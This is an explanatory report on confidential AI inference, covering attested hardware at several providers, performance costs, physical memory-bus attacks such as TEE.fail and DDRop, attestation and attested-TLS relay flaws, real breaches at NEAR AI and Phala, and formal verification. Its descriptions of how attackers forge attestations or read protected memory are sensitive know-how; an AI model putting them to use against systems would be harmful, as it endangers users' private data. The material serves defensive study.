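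Tinfoil offers a chat service for 20 dollars a month and an interface for developers. It publishes its software stack and lets customers verify the protection in their browser. However, this check is only as reliable as the web page that performs it, and that page normally comes from the company being checked. *Private AI inference*, from Chutes, another small provider, describes a protected mode that combines Intel TDX with NVIDIA's confidential mode.

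### OpenAI's two systems

OpenAI's first announcement, in August 2026, was about monitoring for abuse. A cyberattack may look like ordinary research when a provider examines each request separately, so providers want to examine many together. Anthropic had begun requiring business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented an alternative, Private Safety Processing.

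In this system, the customer stores the prompts and responses, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across them and reports to OpenAI only the category and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI promises its staff will not see the content, although it keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*). The August announcement did not mention attested hardware.

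OpenAI introduced that part, Private Inference, at its developer conference on 29 September. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system processes prompts inside attested environments that OpenAI's engineers are not supposed to be able to read. OpenAI was adding computing capacity for a wider release but had given no date. *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the product was at the alpha stage and had no published price. Neither report names the chips or explains what a customer's software checks or which code outsiders can inspect. Those details will determine whether customers can verify as much as Apple allows or only the little that Google does.

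Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists several unsolved challenges that aren't about chips in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, including appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, a company that can't read a conversation will find it harder to judge a customer's complaint about a wrongful suspension.

### What the protection costs

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues, some of them at Phala, published an early benchmark, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. On an H100, confidential mode reduced the throughput (tokens produced per second) of a model with 8 billion parameters by just under 7 per cent. The reduction for a 70-billion-parameter model was close to zero.

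The usual explanation is that the CPU and GPU have to encrypt the data they exchange. A prompt and its answer are about the same size whichever model handles them, so the delay from encryption stays about the same. But producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 16 billion for the smaller model and 140 billion for the larger. Encryption therefore takes up a smaller share of the larger model's total time.

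Asad and Grunseid traced the delay more precisely on NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs by running each workload with and without protection on the same machine. While the model was generating text, encryption itself took only about 0.5 per cent of the processor's time. Most of the delay came from the CPU's commands to the GPU, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer through the encrypted control channel.

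In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model handled eight requests together, and the software sent about 185 commands for each round of eight tokens. Each command added roughly 12 microseconds, or about 2.3 milliseconds per round. This lengthened each round from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds and cut output from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. More requests per round give the GPU more computing to do for the same number of commands, so the researchers expect the added time to fall towards 15 per cent.

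Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of commands and submitting it as a single command. In an artificial test with 181 commands per round, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 to 1.04 times.

A second delay comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts the next round during the copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait. The table shows how much this matters. The smaller model ran on the standard version of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. The larger model, MiniMax-M2.7, ran on a version with fixes for confidential mode. It has 229 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token.

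| Simultaneous requests | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software | MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, modified software |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,828 → 2,513 tokens/s (−34.4%) | 1,703 → 1,644 tokens/s (−3.4%) |
| 32 | 6,931 → 4,534 (−34.6%) | 2,572 → 2,449 (−4.8%) |
| 64 | 11,137 → 6,805 (−38.9%) | 4,170 → 3,943 (−5.4%) |

At 64 requests, users of the smaller model waited 409 milliseconds for the first token instead of 259, and 8.28 milliseconds for each later one instead of 5.48. An operator would need about 64 per cent more GPUs to serve the same traffic. Moving the copy to a separate thread removes nearly all of this loss, because the GPU no longer waits for it. With that change, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU stayed within 0.6 per cent of its normal speed at up to 32 simultaneous requests.

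Most of the remaining slowdown on eight GPUs comes from the encrypted links between them. GPUs that share a model often have to combine partial results after every layer, so a larger batch increases traffic as well as computation. Traffic is heaviest while the model processes the prompt, because the GPUs then exchange results for all of its tokens at once. With 1,024-token prompts, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4 per cent of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long, but only about 3 per cent in repeated tests with 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss for the longer answers and kept 94 per cent of the throughput.

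Copying large files to the GPU is also much slower in confidential mode. In one test, the speed fell from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. At those speeds, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of two. The delay hardly matters to a service that loads a model once and runs it for days, but it could matter to one that switches models often.

Schambach and colleagues found much larger slowdowns on an H200, a later chip related to the H100. With an 8-billion-parameter model, and 128 tokens in and 128 out, they reported a throughput overhead of 62.8 per cent for one request at a time and 35.0 per cent for 64 at a time. The delay between tokens grew by 73.9 and 35.2 per cent respectively. A 35 per cent longer delay means about a quarter less output, so their throughput figures probably overstate the loss if read as simple reductions. Even so, the slowdown is far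 larger than the 7 per cent that Zhu and colleagues measured on the H100. The serving software may explain much of the difference, since Asad and Grunseid found similarly large losses before they modified theirs.

The people who measured the smallest performance losses have a commercial interest in the result, because Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and Phala sells confidential inference. But Asad and Grunseid also published the large losses on standard software and the settings that produced them, so other operators can repeat the tests. An operator who installs standard software and turns on confidential mode should probably plan for a loss closer to a third than to 3 per cent.

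Asad and Grunseid tested only a single machine with eight GPUs, and their results leave out the time needed for attestation and startup. Large services often read prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, which means moving a lot of intermediate data over the network. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network card, so the data has to pass through the CPU in encrypted form. The single-machine tests did not measure how much this slows a service down.

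## What happens when an attacker can touch the machine?

Anyone who can open a server and controls its software can now defeat the memory protection in current Intel and AMD processors with about $160 worth of parts. Researchers published four such attacks between autumn 2025 and September 2026: WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop. All four use an interposer, a small board fitted between a memory module and its slot. The attacks work because Intel and AMD left out two protections so that their server chips could encrypt very large memories.

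### Repeated patterns and old data

Today's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same data twice to the same physical address under the same key produces the same encrypted block (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Suppose a clinic's program writes each patient's test result to one address, and an observer sees the encrypted blocks 7f3a, 02c9 and 7f3a in turn. He can't decrypt them, but he knows that the first and third patients had the same result. If he then sends in a sample that he knows is negative and sees 7f3a, he can read every later result. This works only where a block has few possible values, since a block that holds a long random number would almost never repeat.

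The other missing protection is freshness. Suppose a protected program allows three wrong guesses at a four-digit PIN and keeps the count in encrypted memory. While the count is 0, the attacker copies the encrypted block that holds it. He guesses wrongly, the program writes a new block with a count of 1, and he puts the old block back. The program reads 0 again, so he can try all 10,000 PINs without decrypting anything. An authentication code stored with the block, as in TDX's optional mode, does not prevent this, because the attacker can restore the old code along with the old block, and the two still match.

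Early SGX, on PCs, used counters to prevent both problems. It added one to a block's counter on each write and used the counter in encrypting the block, according to *SecScale* (2024). The same test result would therefore look different in encrypted form each time it was written, and an old block would not decrypt correctly under the new count. An attacker might also restore the old counter, so SGX arranged the counters in a Merkle tree whose top stayed inside the processor.

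The tree grows with the memory, and so does the time the processor spends checking it. If each node covers eight below it, 512 megabytes of 64-byte blocks need eight levels and a terabyte needs twelve. Eight-byte counters for a terabyte would also take up 128 gigabytes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave up the counters to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

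### Four attacks in a year

In all four attacks, the attacker has physical access to the server and controls its host software. The costs below come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work on Battering RAM; Chuang and colleagues; and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory.

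| Attack | Memory | Cost of device | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Read a TDX machine's memory and forged a measurement |

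In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone monitoring the wiring between processor and memory could see which memory addresses an enclave used. Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for an estimate that the equipment cost about $170,000. Chuang's team built their own equipment from second-hand parts with only tweezers and simple soldering irons, although companies whose products relied on TEEs had often argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and costly equipment.

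WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks, in which the device records encrypted traffic without changing it. Both exploit deterministic encryption by matching repeated blocks to known contents, much as the observer did with the clinic's test results, and working out secret keys from them. WireTap did this to SGX on older Xeon servers. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which the newest confidential virtual machines use, and recovered an Intel attestation key by observing a single signing operation.

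TEE.fail also affected AMD's newest processors, which hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor to stop earlier attacks that read it through software. This feature did not help because the interposer reads the memory wiring directly. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside an SEV-SNP machine. The program took the same time whatever the key was, which stops an attacker who measures time, but its encrypted blocks still differed with the key.

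Battering RAM is an active attack. Its interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor's access checks don't cover. SGX and TDX machines look for such duplicate addresses, according to Wilke, but the interposer evades the check because the machines run it only at startup. DDR5's redesigned command format blocks this technique, so it was still unclear whether an active attack on current servers was practical.

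DDRop showed that it was, using an interposer that makes chosen writes disappear, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The effect is the same as putting back the old PIN count, except that the new count is never stored. De Meulemeester and colleagues used the interposer on the tables that specify which parts of a TDX machine's memory each virtual machine may use. When Intel's trusted firmware tried to clear a new table, the interposer dropped the write, and the table kept contents that the researchers had prepared. A virtual machine they controlled could then reach any address in the server's memory.

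In TDX's default mode, the researchers used this access to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation showed nothing unusual.

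TDX's stronger optional mode prevented that attack, but the researchers could still forge the measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves. They overwrote MRTD, the register that holds the initial firmware's measurement, with the value of a trusted program, and the processor signed the forged value. The other four registers offer little protection here, because rogue firmware could fill them with whatever values the user expects. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

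### What one stolen key can do

Reading one server's memory gives a thief the data on that server, but taking the server's attestation key lets the thief deceive people who have never sent it anything.

In the earlier hospital example, Chuang and colleagues' attack would give a forger the computer-specific key used to certify the key that signs quotes. The forger could then certify their own signing keys and sign quotes on any computer, even one with no protected hardware. They could write in the measurements the hospital expects and fill the 64-byte field with a hash of the hospital's nonce and their own public key. The quote would pass every check, and the hospital would encrypt its patient notes in a form the forger could decrypt.

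Requiring the latest firmware would not help, because the researchers took the key from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. Intel could revoke the key, but only after someone noticed the theft and worked out which machine the key came from.

Some networks make a single breach worse by sharing secrets among all their members. Secret, a blockchain system for private contracts, keeps the same master key in an enclave on every validator, the computers that run the network. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network. They did not need the attestation key. They also examined BuilderNet, whose operators assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX machines. A dishonest operator could learn about other people's trades, place its own first and profit without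 detection.

NVIDIA's GPU attestation failed along with the CPU's, although nobody had extracted a key from a GPU. A remote user relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to check the GPU, so a forged CPU quote makes that check worthless. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, and ran AI workloads with no protection. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, which Phala and NEAR AI both use. Placing the GPU's report inside the CPU quote, as Manifold Labs does, would not stop an attacker who can forge the whole quote.

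### Whose problem is physical access?

Intel and AMD reply that they never promised to stop such attacks. Their memory encryption is meant to protect against someone who removes memory chips and reads them elsewhere, not against someone who attaches a device to a running machine. Intel (2025) points to a paper that its engineers published in 2021, before any of the four attacks, and says that its encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers. It did not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities and told users to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

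The chip makers' position is reasonable for a large cloud company's data centre. An attacker would have to get past guards and locked racks, install the device and take over the host's software. *Proof of Cloud* argues that the company itself has little reason to try, since being caught would cost it far more in lost business than it could gain from one customer's secrets.

Customers buy confidential computing largely because they do not want to trust whoever runs the machine, and the operator usually has physical access to it. Schneier (2025) accepts in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacks need physical access, but says this is "exactly the threat model" enclaves are supposed to defend against. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop needs only one brief visit to the machine, after which the attacker can work entirely through software. They list several ways to get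 that access, including through technicians, tampering during delivery and government compulsion.

A standard quote also doesn't show a remote user where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that include an attestation check. An attacker could silently redirect some of these connections, including some in Meta's Private Processing, to a different machine. Sakurai argues that if both machines run the same approved software, the redirection matters only when the attacker can physically attack the second one. On that view, binding the encryption key to the quote still works as long as the private key stays inside the protected machine, but an attacker could use an interposer to extract it.

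Changing the memory encryption would require new chips, since Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix current ones with a microcode update. Several groups are therefore trying to show users where a machine is or who looks after it:

- *Proof of Cloud* links the TDX quote to a second signed statement from a TPM that the cloud company has certified. Sakurai notes that producing the TPM's statement takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds and that TPMs have had flaws of their own.
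- AMD offers registered cloud companies a special attestation key, so that a valid signature identifies the company. It works only on AMD machines and appears to be closed to other organisations.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner sign a certificate for its machines, but only for SGX and TDX.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared public list of machines and their locations. Adding one requires costly checks, such as a visit by members, and a majority vote.
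- TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own design, lets any organisation sign the unique identity number of each processor it manages. The user compares that number with the one in the quote. The comparison took about five milliseconds in tests, and the design covers Intel, AMD and Arm.

An organisation's list of approved processors also limits the damage from a stolen key. Intel's certificate for the key includes the identity number of the processor it came from, so a quote forged with a key from an unlisted processor won't match the list. But if a technician steals a key from a listed machine, quotes forged with it will pass the check. Sakurai's threat model excludes this case and makes the organisation responsible for its own physical security. The user still has to trust that the organisation guards its machines.

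### Flaws that need no physical access

Software-only attacks have a longer history and still turn up regularly, though chip makers can often fix them with updates that users can then require when they check a quote. XCA's *Mior* (2026) let a malicious hypervisor read and change the memory of SEV-SNP machines by interfering with the setup of their protections. *SKYFALL* recovered data from such machines through traces left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. Wilke found that an attacker can interrupt SEV-SNP machines after every instruction to track their activity, and that TDX's defence against this has a flaw. However, an update may not always help once an attacker has stolen a chip's secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which each chip derives its attestation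 keys. Because those keys depend on the firmware version, an attacker with this secret could probably produce the key for a repaired version too.

### Who holds the hardware

Physical attacks add fairly little risk for a bank that rents confidential virtual machines from a large cloud company. The bank worries mostly about hackers, other customers and careless administrators, and none of them can install an interposer remotely. The risk is greater if its likely adversary is a government that can order the cloud company to open a rack. Physical attacks are also a greater concern for Meta's Private Processing. Meta guards its buildings well, but the hardware is supposed to keep Meta itself from reading people's messages.

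When the host is unknown, attestation alone gives much weaker protection. The owner of a computer on a marketplace such as Manifold Labs' can tamper with it undisturbed for weeks. If the marketplace accepts any genuine Intel processor, a forger with one stolen key can join without having a protected machine. Attestation still stops owners unwilling to attempt such attacks, which may be enough for a public model and prompts of little value. It is a poor choice for trade secrets or medical records unless the customer can also find out who holds the machine.

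A host with a motive to cheat is harder to deal with than an unknown host. Suppose an AI company uses attestation to show a regulator which model it ran. Secrecy hardly matters, because the company already knows the data, and the regulator only needs to know that the report is genuine. But the company holds the machine, can practise attacks on spare ones and gains directly from a false report. Accepting reports only from listed processors does not help if the company itself controls physical access to them. The regulator would need someone else to control that access, which would be even harder to arrange if a rival state owned the machines.

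## Why can a valid attestation still mislead?

A genuine attestation from untampered hardware can still give a user false confidence. The signature covers some hashes and a short free field, but the user draws a broader conclusion from it, such as "nobody else can read my prompt". That conclusion can be wrong because something outside the hashes affects the program, the program has a bug, the operator left the protection off, or the evidence belongs to another connection or task. All four have happened in AI services or in the software they use.

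### Inputs outside the measurement

The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Processing before it launched and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*). Several would have let an attacker read messages while the attestation stayed valid.

In one case, the servers loaded a configuration file after the hardware took the measurement. The file could set environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. One of these makes Linux load extra code into a program. An insider at Meta could have used it to add code that copied every message, without changing the measurement. Meta now rejects dangerous variables and restricts the characters that the others may contain.

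The measurement also left out the tables in which the host describes a virtual machine's hardware to its operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have added a fake device with access to protected memory to these tables. The operating system would have accepted the device, and the attacker could have read messages and keys through it. Meta wrote a boot loader that checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

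The phone's checks had two other flaws. An AMD chip's signing key depends on its firmware version, which should stop old firmware from passing for new. WhatsApp's app lost this protection because it took the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware fills in, instead of from AMD's certificate for the key. An attacker in control of old, flawed firmware could have entered a newer number. The report also contained no random value from the phone, so someone who broke into one protected machine once could have kept its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere and kept receiving users' messages indefinitely. Meta responded by including a random number from each connection in the report.

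Meta resolved 16 of the issues before launch and partly resolved four more. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons for each. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to how Meta built the system, not to TEEs themselves, but expects other services to repeat them. Its auditors think the developers would have found many of the flaws by deliberately testing the system with bad inputs.

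### Bugs in the attested program

In November 2026 an intruder got into a protected server at NEAR AI, a small provider of private inference, through a flaw in the software that runs its models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that confidential computing does not protect against such flaws.

The software was SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Its function for updating a model's weights can execute code contained in the data it receives. Miller explains that operators are meant to protect this function with an administrator password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. Only the company's proxy shielded the function from the internet, and a bug in the proxy let an outside request through. The intruder used the two flaws together between 6 and 8 November.

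On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including confidential ones. They also reached other systems and downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the protected hardware. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had read stored conversations from its chat service. A customer who checked the attestation during the break-in would probably have noticed nothing, because the intruder took over a program that was already running.

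The missing password had been publicly visible for months. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It did not notice that one of those functions could run code, or that the proxy had a bug. Publishing the code therefore gave honest reviewers a good chance to find the flaw, but the attacker found the parts teemoon had missed before any of them did.

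### Servers with the protection off

While building protected software, developers often run it in a special mode that lets them look inside it, since it is otherwise hard to debug. A Phala server that handled customers' prompts was in such a mode when an attacker broke in, also in November 2026. According to Miller, the attacker also had to get past Phala's outer defences, and did so through the company's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected hardware. He thinks the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) likewise notes that the attacker could read requests even though the hardware worked as designed.

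Phala had some warning, because Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems in which customers' traffic passed through software in a developer mode.

OpenRouter has not named the three providers it removed after the Dragos study, but Miller writes that Phala was "apparently" one of them. If so, providers that use TEEs would account for one of the three removals while handling at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, which would be a poor record. Three cases are too few, though, to show that these providers are more careless than others.

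Attackers can also compromise protected machines through the systems used to manage them. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes an earlier attack in June, in which a bug in a management interface let someone add a malicious script to customers' confidential virtual machines. The script may have read settings that the machines had decrypted, which could include passwords and keys. The attack ran for about a day, and Phala says a customer noticed it before the company's monitoring did.

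An operator may also perform a check and then ignore the result. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined the route that encrypted prompts take from Venice's customers through a gateway run by Phala. The gateway checked the next machine's attestation and recorded the result, but on Venice's route it did not stop if the check failed. It also ran a development version of its software and assembled some of its code at startup, so the measurement did not identify exactly which code was running. Nor could the attestation show whether an administrator's login key was present. Bednar still thinks the arrangement gives customers much more evidence than a promise not to keep logs.

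### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

A user can also receive a valid attestation from a machine other than the one they are connected to. Most services send attestations over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some designs, known as attested TLS, include the attestation in the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys.

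When a customer connects to a bank, the certificate identifies the bank. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two attested TLS protocols, one by Intel and one a proposed standard, that replace the certificate with attestation evidence. The user learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker who has compromised one machine anywhere can therefore divert the user's connection to it, which is called a diversion attack.

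The hospital in the earlier example prevented a relay attack by checking that the quote covered the protected machine's public key. In attested TLS, that defence fails if an attacker has obtained the matching private key. The attacker intercepts the hospital's connection, opens another one to the protected machine and passes on the hospital's nonce. The attacker then forwards the machine's fresh quote to the hospital and uses the stolen key to complete the handshake. Every check succeeds, but the hospital's encrypted connection ends at the attacker's computer.

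In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) report that seven ways of tying evidence to a handshake all fail against this attack. They used ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks in a mathematical model of a protocol. The seven include using the client's random numbers, the server's public key and several combinations. The attacker can make the nonce and the public key the same in both connections, but not the secret that the two ends of each connection work out between them. The keys that finally protect the data depend on this secret and on handshake messages that do not yet exist when the server sends its evidence.

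Meta's fix for the missing random number therefore prevents an attacker from replaying an old report, but not from relaying a new one. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's system vulnerable, along with Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems.

People disagree about how much this matters, mainly because the attacker needs a private key that should never leave the protected machine. Sakurai argues that, under the assumptions of his design, a key can leak only through a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues reply that software inside the virtual machine generates the key, so an attacker might predict it if the random numbers are poor or if someone has copied the machine's state. They point to a fault that made some AMD processors return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, but they do not show that it exposed a key in any real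 service.

The NEAR AI case is also evidence against Sakurai's assumption. An intruder who can run code inside a protected machine can already read its requests, but may also be able to copy its key. The intruder could then use a relay to read new connections after losing access to the machine, until the machine replaced its key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats diversion and relay as two versions of one problem. In both, the client sends its secrets to a receiver that the attacker can read, while a genuine protected service does the expected work.

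The relay flaw has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10, whereas the physical attack TEE.fail has none. Sardar and colleagues cite this as a sign that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because Intel chose not to register such physical attacks as vulnerabilities. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the research but argues that only one way of binding evidence to a connection has failed. Anjuna sells a product that it says already avoids the problem.

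### Approved software doing a different task

Evidence from the right machine may still not describe the task that the customer paid for. In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, Kang and his colleagues audited six AI systems that use TEEs and found nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, verification could succeed even though the service was using a different model. In others, nobody had checked the generation settings, which can include how much randomness the model uses in choosing words. Some systems also lacked evidence that the CPU and the GPU had taken part in the same computation, so a customer might see valid reports from both chips without knowing whether either had helped produce the answer.

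Measuring the program alone verifies only F in the claim y = F(W, x), not the weights W. For example, Bednar found that Venice's attestation did not cover the model's weights. Such gaps matter more to someone who has tested a model and needs answers from that same model than to someone who only wants a private conversation.

### Tying evidence to the connection

A nonce prevents replay only if it comes from the user's side. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) points out that if the server picks the nonce, an operator can prepare the evidence in advance and then change the software.

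Sardar's remedy for relay attacks is to attest after the handshake. The two sides first set up an ordinary TLS connection. Each then derives a value from the secret they share, and the server includes this value in its evidence. A relaying attacker has two connections with different secrets, so evidence made for one does not match the other. In April 2026 Sardar knew of no attack on this method, but he and others were still working on a formal proof that it is secure. The company Privasys switched two of its several vulnerable products to this method in September.

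Once the connection is open, an application could start sending data before the check on the machine has finished. At a meeting recorded in IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters said he could not see how a formal analysis would rule this out. Anjuna's alternative is to check the machine first and only then give it a secret that it needs to receive data.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on attested connections. The group's charter (IETF, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*) calls for fresh evidence on each connection and for formal analysis while the standard is being written. By autumn 2026 the group had adopted only a document on goals and uses, according to IETF's list of its drafts, and the competing protocols were still individual proposals. One puts the evidence in the handshake. Another, *Remote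 Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), sends it after the handshake, and Trail of Bits recommends that scheme. Until there is a standard, companies that want attested connections have to choose a design themselves.

### Less code and more reviewers

Operators can reduce the number of possible flaws by putting less software in the protected machine. NEAR AI's intruder, for example, could not have used the weight-update function if the server had not included it. But operators can remove only so much, because serving a large model at high speed requires an operating system, GPU drivers and a complicated program such as SGLang.

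More reviewers would help too. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice's encrypted service, a 2025 review of dstack. None of the private inference providers he knows of pays outsiders to report flaws in it. Most of the work falls to volunteers. They had reviewed the affected code four times since March without catching the flaw that KTibow later found in Venice's encryption. Miller did one of those reviews and Bednar did two.

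Sardar and colleagues note that security firms often leave out formal analysis, so a paid expert review may also miss subtle flaws in how a protocol works.

Reviews are harder to arrange when the provider wants to keep its code secret. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running the review inside a TEE. One protected machine compiles source code s into program m and signs a statement that m came from s. Another runs automated tests on s and signs the result. If a server then attests that it is running m, the customer can conclude that m came from source that passed the tests, without seeing s or m.

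Imamura's prototype used Intel SGX and Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems. A customer would learn only what such tools can detect and would have to trust the hardware at every step. Automated tools might well have flagged a missing password at NEAR AI, but they could not have shown that an operator would keep a server out of developer mode.

### Proving that a program cannot leak

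Tests and reviews can find bugs, but they can't show that none remain. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Kang argues that confidential inference needs formal verification because contracts have failed to prevent data retention. He cites the software company Notion, which disclosed that Fireworks AI, an inference provider, had kept data despite a contractual promise to retain none. He and his collaborators have built two prototypes.

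Bastion presents a proof about llama2.c, an existing program that runs Llama 2 models. The proof shows that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one private channel. This holds for any weights that fit the layout of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so nobody can make the program write a log file by giving it specially chosen weights. Because the proof covers the compiled program rather than the source code, a compiler bug can't invalidate it.

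Bastion does not show that the model's answers are correct. Any software that reads from the private channel also needs its own proof or review, because it could store everything it receives.

Verity covers more, but its developers had to design the service for verification from the start. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 0.6 billion parameters. Its proofs cover both inference and delivery of the response. They show that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel.

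Ordinary checks for memory errors would not guarantee this. A language model stores intermediate results while it writes, and a server may reuse that memory for the next customer. In Kang's example, remnants of Alice's request about her medical records could influence Bob's later answer even though every memory access was valid. Let R(h, W, x) be the response to request x from a model with weights W, after the server has handled a history h of earlier requests. The property can then be written as

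R(h, W, x) = R(h′, W, x) for all histories h and h′

If any part of Alice's request could change Bob's answer, two histories that differ only in that part would produce different answers, and the equation would be false. Here x must include any random numbers used to choose words, because otherwise two correct runs could differ by chance.

The user still needs attestation to learn that the verified program is the one on the server. The proof therefore does not protect the user if the quote is forged or the server is in a mode that lets its operator look inside. The proof also rests on assumptions about the hardware and the surrounding software, and it covers only the properties in its specification. If the specification leaves out response time, for instance, the proof does not rule out leaks through timing.

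The models are also small. MiniMax-M2.7, the larger model in Asad and Grunseid's speed tests, has more than 30 times as many parameters as the Llama model. Size may not be the main obstacle, since Bastion's proof already holds for any weights in the right layout. Commercial services handle many customers' requests together, divide the work among several GPUs and update their software often. Developers would have to extend the proofs to all of that code and repair them whenever it changed.

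## How can a short proof replace repeating the computation?

Users of Bastion and Verity still rely on a chip for evidence that the verified program ran. A SNARK lets a user check the run itself without trusting the machine that produced the proof. SNARKs combine algebra with random questions that a cheating prover cannot predict. Freivalds' check of a matrix product uses both in a simple form.

### One random vector

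Take two small tables of numbers:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The product of A and B is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose a prover returns a table C that has 51 in place of 50. The verifier picks a vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the verifier rejects. With r = (1, 0), both A(Br) and Cr are (19, 43), so the verifier accepts, because the zero in r cancels the column of C that contains the error.

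To find the chance of missing an error, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong anywhere, D has a nonzero entry d in some row and some column j. That row's entry in Dr has the form

d × rⱼ + s

where s depends only on the other entries of r. The verifier misses this error only if the expression equals zero, and at most one value of rⱼ makes it zero. This is why a verifier who picks rⱼ from {0, 1} by tossing a coin misses it at most half the time. In the example, the only nonzero entry of D is −1 in the last column, so the verifier misses it exactly when r₂ = 0.

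A single check is much more reliable if the verifier chooses the entries of r from a larger set. Proof systems calculate in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around at p as a clock does at 12. Division also works in this field. With p = 5, 4 divided by 3 is 3, because 3 × 3 = 9, which wraps around to 4. If the verifier picks each entry of r at random from all p values, at most one value of rⱼ hides the error, so a single check misses it with probability at most 1/p. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is less than one in two quintillion, and a verifier tossing coins would need 61 rounds to do as well. The entries of the tables must be smaller than p, or two different numbers could look the same after wrapping around.

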